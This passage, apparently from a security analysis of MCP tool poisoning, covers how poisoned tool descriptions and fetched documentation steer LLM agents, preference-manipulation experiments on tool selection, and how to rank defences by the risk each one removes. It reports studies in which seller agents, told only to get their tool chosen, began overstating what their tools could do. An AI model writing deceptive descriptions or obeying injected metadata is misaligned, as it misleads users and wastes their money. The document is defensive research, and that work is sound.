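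Context7 delivered the rules in response to a documentation request, so they weren't tool metadata. But if a server copied such rules into its tool descriptions, they would reach the model as soon as the agent connected and could affect even users who never looked up the fake library.

Registry listings are less useful to an attacker who can change only text, because the model doesn't normally read a server's summary in the official MCP registry. If an agent searches a registry and chooses servers itself, however, the summary enters its context. An attacker who can change the server's address in the listing isn't limited to text, since the new address can lead to new code.

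Sandboxing the server and vetting its code do little against any of these attackers, because the code is not malicious. Pinning helps if the text is part of a fixed tool definition, but not if the server fetches fresh documentation for each request. The remaining defences are to review outside text as carefully as instructions to the agent, and to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

### Sellers who want their tools chosen

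A seller may have no wish to steal anything. It may simply want agents to choose its tool over its rivals', because it earns money from each call or from advertising. Its own code can't help it win the choice, since that code normally runs only after the agent has chosen. (A malicious local server could delete its rivals from the host's configuration, but this seller's code is honest.)

An instruction to always use one company's tool can be tool poisoning if it works against the user's interest, but sales language such as "fast and reliable" is not, because it contains no instruction. *MCP-38* lists "preference manipulation" as a separate threat. Its examples include descriptions stuffed with hundreds of search terms and words such as "recommended" or "most secure".

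Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, tested this on eight kinds of server, including weather, web search and cryptocurrency analysis. In each test, one manipulated server competed with five others that did the same job, and the agent received ten ordinary requests. The researchers ran five models, released in 2024 and 2025, in the host Cline.

Adding "This is the best tool in the world" to a tool's description made models choose it for every request in almost all combinations of model and server. Because people might notice such a boast, the researchers also had GPT-4o write subtler advertisements and revise them over several rounds to look less suspicious. Tools whose descriptions implied an expert's recommendation were chosen for 100% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 22.5% with GPT-4o. Models acting as judges flagged none of these revised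 descriptions, compared with 10% of the originals and 37.5% of the plain boasts.

The advantage of a manipulative description may not last if every server uses one. In a small test with a time-telling tool, six of eight servers had manipulative descriptions, but three of the five models consistently chose a server without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that so much praise in the descriptions may have made the models less likely to choose the servers that used it.

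*MPMA* compares its results with a baseline of 16.67%, which assumes that an agent would otherwise choose each of the six servers equally often. That assumption is doubtful. Haochuan Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of identical listings, and they chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. List order probably can't explain the largest effects in *MPMA*, but it may explain the smaller ones.

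Even when agents choose one server unusually often, users aren't necessarily harmed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared groups of five servers with equivalent functions, in which one server's description followed a documentation standard. Agents chose that server 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A clear description can legitimately help an agent choose, so the harm to the user depends on whether the agent picks a worse tool.

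Haochuan Wang tested this by adding praise, with no factual claims about what the tool could do, to tools that couldn't do the job. The praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool's numerical limit was too low, such as 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised the smaller model's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and the larger model's from 0% to 21%. Wang fixed the main hypotheses in advance but made this comparison between kinds of limit afterwards, and the results are provisional until independent ratings of the phrases are complete.

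Users' losses can be much larger when many sellers compete. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built markets from real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. AI agents wrote the descriptions of ten competing tools over nineteen rounds. The agents were told only to get their tool chosen more often, with no mention of exaggeration or honesty. The buyers were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

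With all five models tested, sellers began to overstate what their tools could do. With four of the models, buyers still mostly found a tool that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other's claims until the descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first. The share of Amazon questions that the tools buyers chose could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. For Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%.

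The tools' code never changed, so the descriptions alone caused the decline. However, the market was artificial in that buyers couldn't see sellers' names, prices or past usage. A real buyer might learn to avoid a tool that kept failing.

Vetting code and sandboxing don't address this problem, and pinning would only preserve the exaggerated description. Limiting the agent's authority reduces the harm from a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. Haochuan Wang found that listing limits in structured fields, with no sales text, raised the smaller model's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Sellers can still put false values in such fields, so Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish records of what each tool actually returns.

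### An agent with nothing else to misuse

Suppose an agent has one connected server, no other tools and no private data. The user asks for the weather, and the server's operator wants the agent to give the wrong forecast. The operator can return a false forecast from the server's code, so a poisoned description adds almost no risk.

Metadata can still affect answers that don't use the tool, as AMZPRO's description did when it changed the language of ChatGPT's reply. It might also make the agent call a paid tool repeatedly, a kind of attack that the Coalition for Secure AI calls "denial of wallet" and groups with resource exhaustion. A spending cap would limit the loss.

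A user can easily break these conditions by typing a password into the conversation or connecting a mailbox, which gives the agent access to data worth stealing. A local server can still be dangerous even if the agent is harmless, because the server's code can read the disk unless a sandbox stops it.

### The added risk in numbers

The decisive-vector test gives a yes-or-no answer for an attack that works reliably. Real attacks sometimes fail, so a defender also needs to know how much poisoning changes the chance of harm. If the text and the code succeed independently of each other, poisoning again adds a risk of *m*(1 − *c*), where *m* is the chance that the text succeeds and *c* is the chance that the code does.

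Suppose the text succeeds 40% of the time, the code succeeds 95% of the time without a sandbox, and a sandbox stops 90% of the code attacks that would otherwise succeed. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes a successful attack causes the same loss by either route.

| Situation | Code alone | Code and text | Added by the text | Range if not independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 0 to 5 points |
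| Sandbox | 9.5% | 45.7% | 36.2 points | 30.5 to 40 points |
| Code can't reach the user | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 40 points |

The last column covers every possible correlation between the two routes. The added risk is the probability that the text succeeds and the code fails, which equals *m* minus the probability that both succeed. The text adds less risk if both routes tend to succeed against the same careless users, and more if it tends to succeed where the code fails. The latter could happen with a host like VS Code, which approves calls automatically when the user turns on the sandbox.

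With these numbers, correlation changes the size of the added risk but not the ranking of the three situations. Poisoning adds at most 5 points without a sandbox and at least 30.5 with one. These bounds assume that the poisoned text doesn't expose the server, which would lower the code's chances of success.

The added risk also can't exceed *m*, the chance that the model carries out the attack. In the July 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, poisoning would add at most 1.5 percentage points of risk in a single run, even where the code could do nothing.

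Unequal losses can matter more than correlation. Write *L*<sub>code</sub>, *L*<sub>text</sub> and *L*<sub>both</sub> for the losses when only the code succeeds, only the text succeeds, or both do. The expected loss that the text adds is then:

added loss = P(text only) × *L*<sub>text</sub> + P(both) × (*L*<sub>both</sub> − *L*<sub>code</sub>)

Suppose, without a sandbox, the code steals a key worth $10,000, while the text gets the agent to copy a company database worth $100,000 that the code can't reach. If the losses add up when both routes succeed, the text adds an expected loss of 0.02 × $100,000 + 0.38 × $100,000, or $40,000. The expected loss from the code alone is $9,500. The text still matters here when *c* is high, because the two routes lead to different assets.

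Poisoned text can also add little risk. If the code copies an entire mailbox worth $100,000 and the text gets only one email worth $1,000, the text adds $20 to the expected loss, because the email adds nothing when the attacker already has the mailbox.

### Which defence to choose first

The same invented figures show why the order of defences matters. Blocking every poisoned description on an unprotected machine would lower the chance of theft from 97% to 95%. A sandbox alone would lower it to 45.7%, and adding a block on every poisoned description would lower it to 9.5%. A defender who starts by scanning metadata may therefore see little benefit, even though scanning could remove most of the risk that remains once a sandbox is installed.

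Vetting code is most useful for local servers with broad privileges. It becomes less useful as the sandbox gets stricter, and a user can't do it for a remote server whose operator keeps the code private. Pinning metadata is most useful when the user has good reason to trust the original description and wants to know if someone changes it.

Limiting the agent's authority helps in more of these cases than any other defence, because it reduces the damage from poisoned descriptions, tool results and outside documents. Microsoft recommends "least agency" in addition to least privilege, meaning that a company should restrict both which data the agent can access and how much it can do without a person's approval. In practice, the company turns off tools the agent doesn't need and requires approval for actions such as sharing files outside the company. These limits make the agent less useful, so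 they make the most sense for tools and data that the task doesn't require.

Many of these limits have to be in the host. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared existing defences with the places where a defence could first stop each attack and where a second could catch what the first missed. They found that most defences focus on individual tools, leaving persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. A company that buys only a tool scanner may therefore have no second defence when a poisoned description gets past it.
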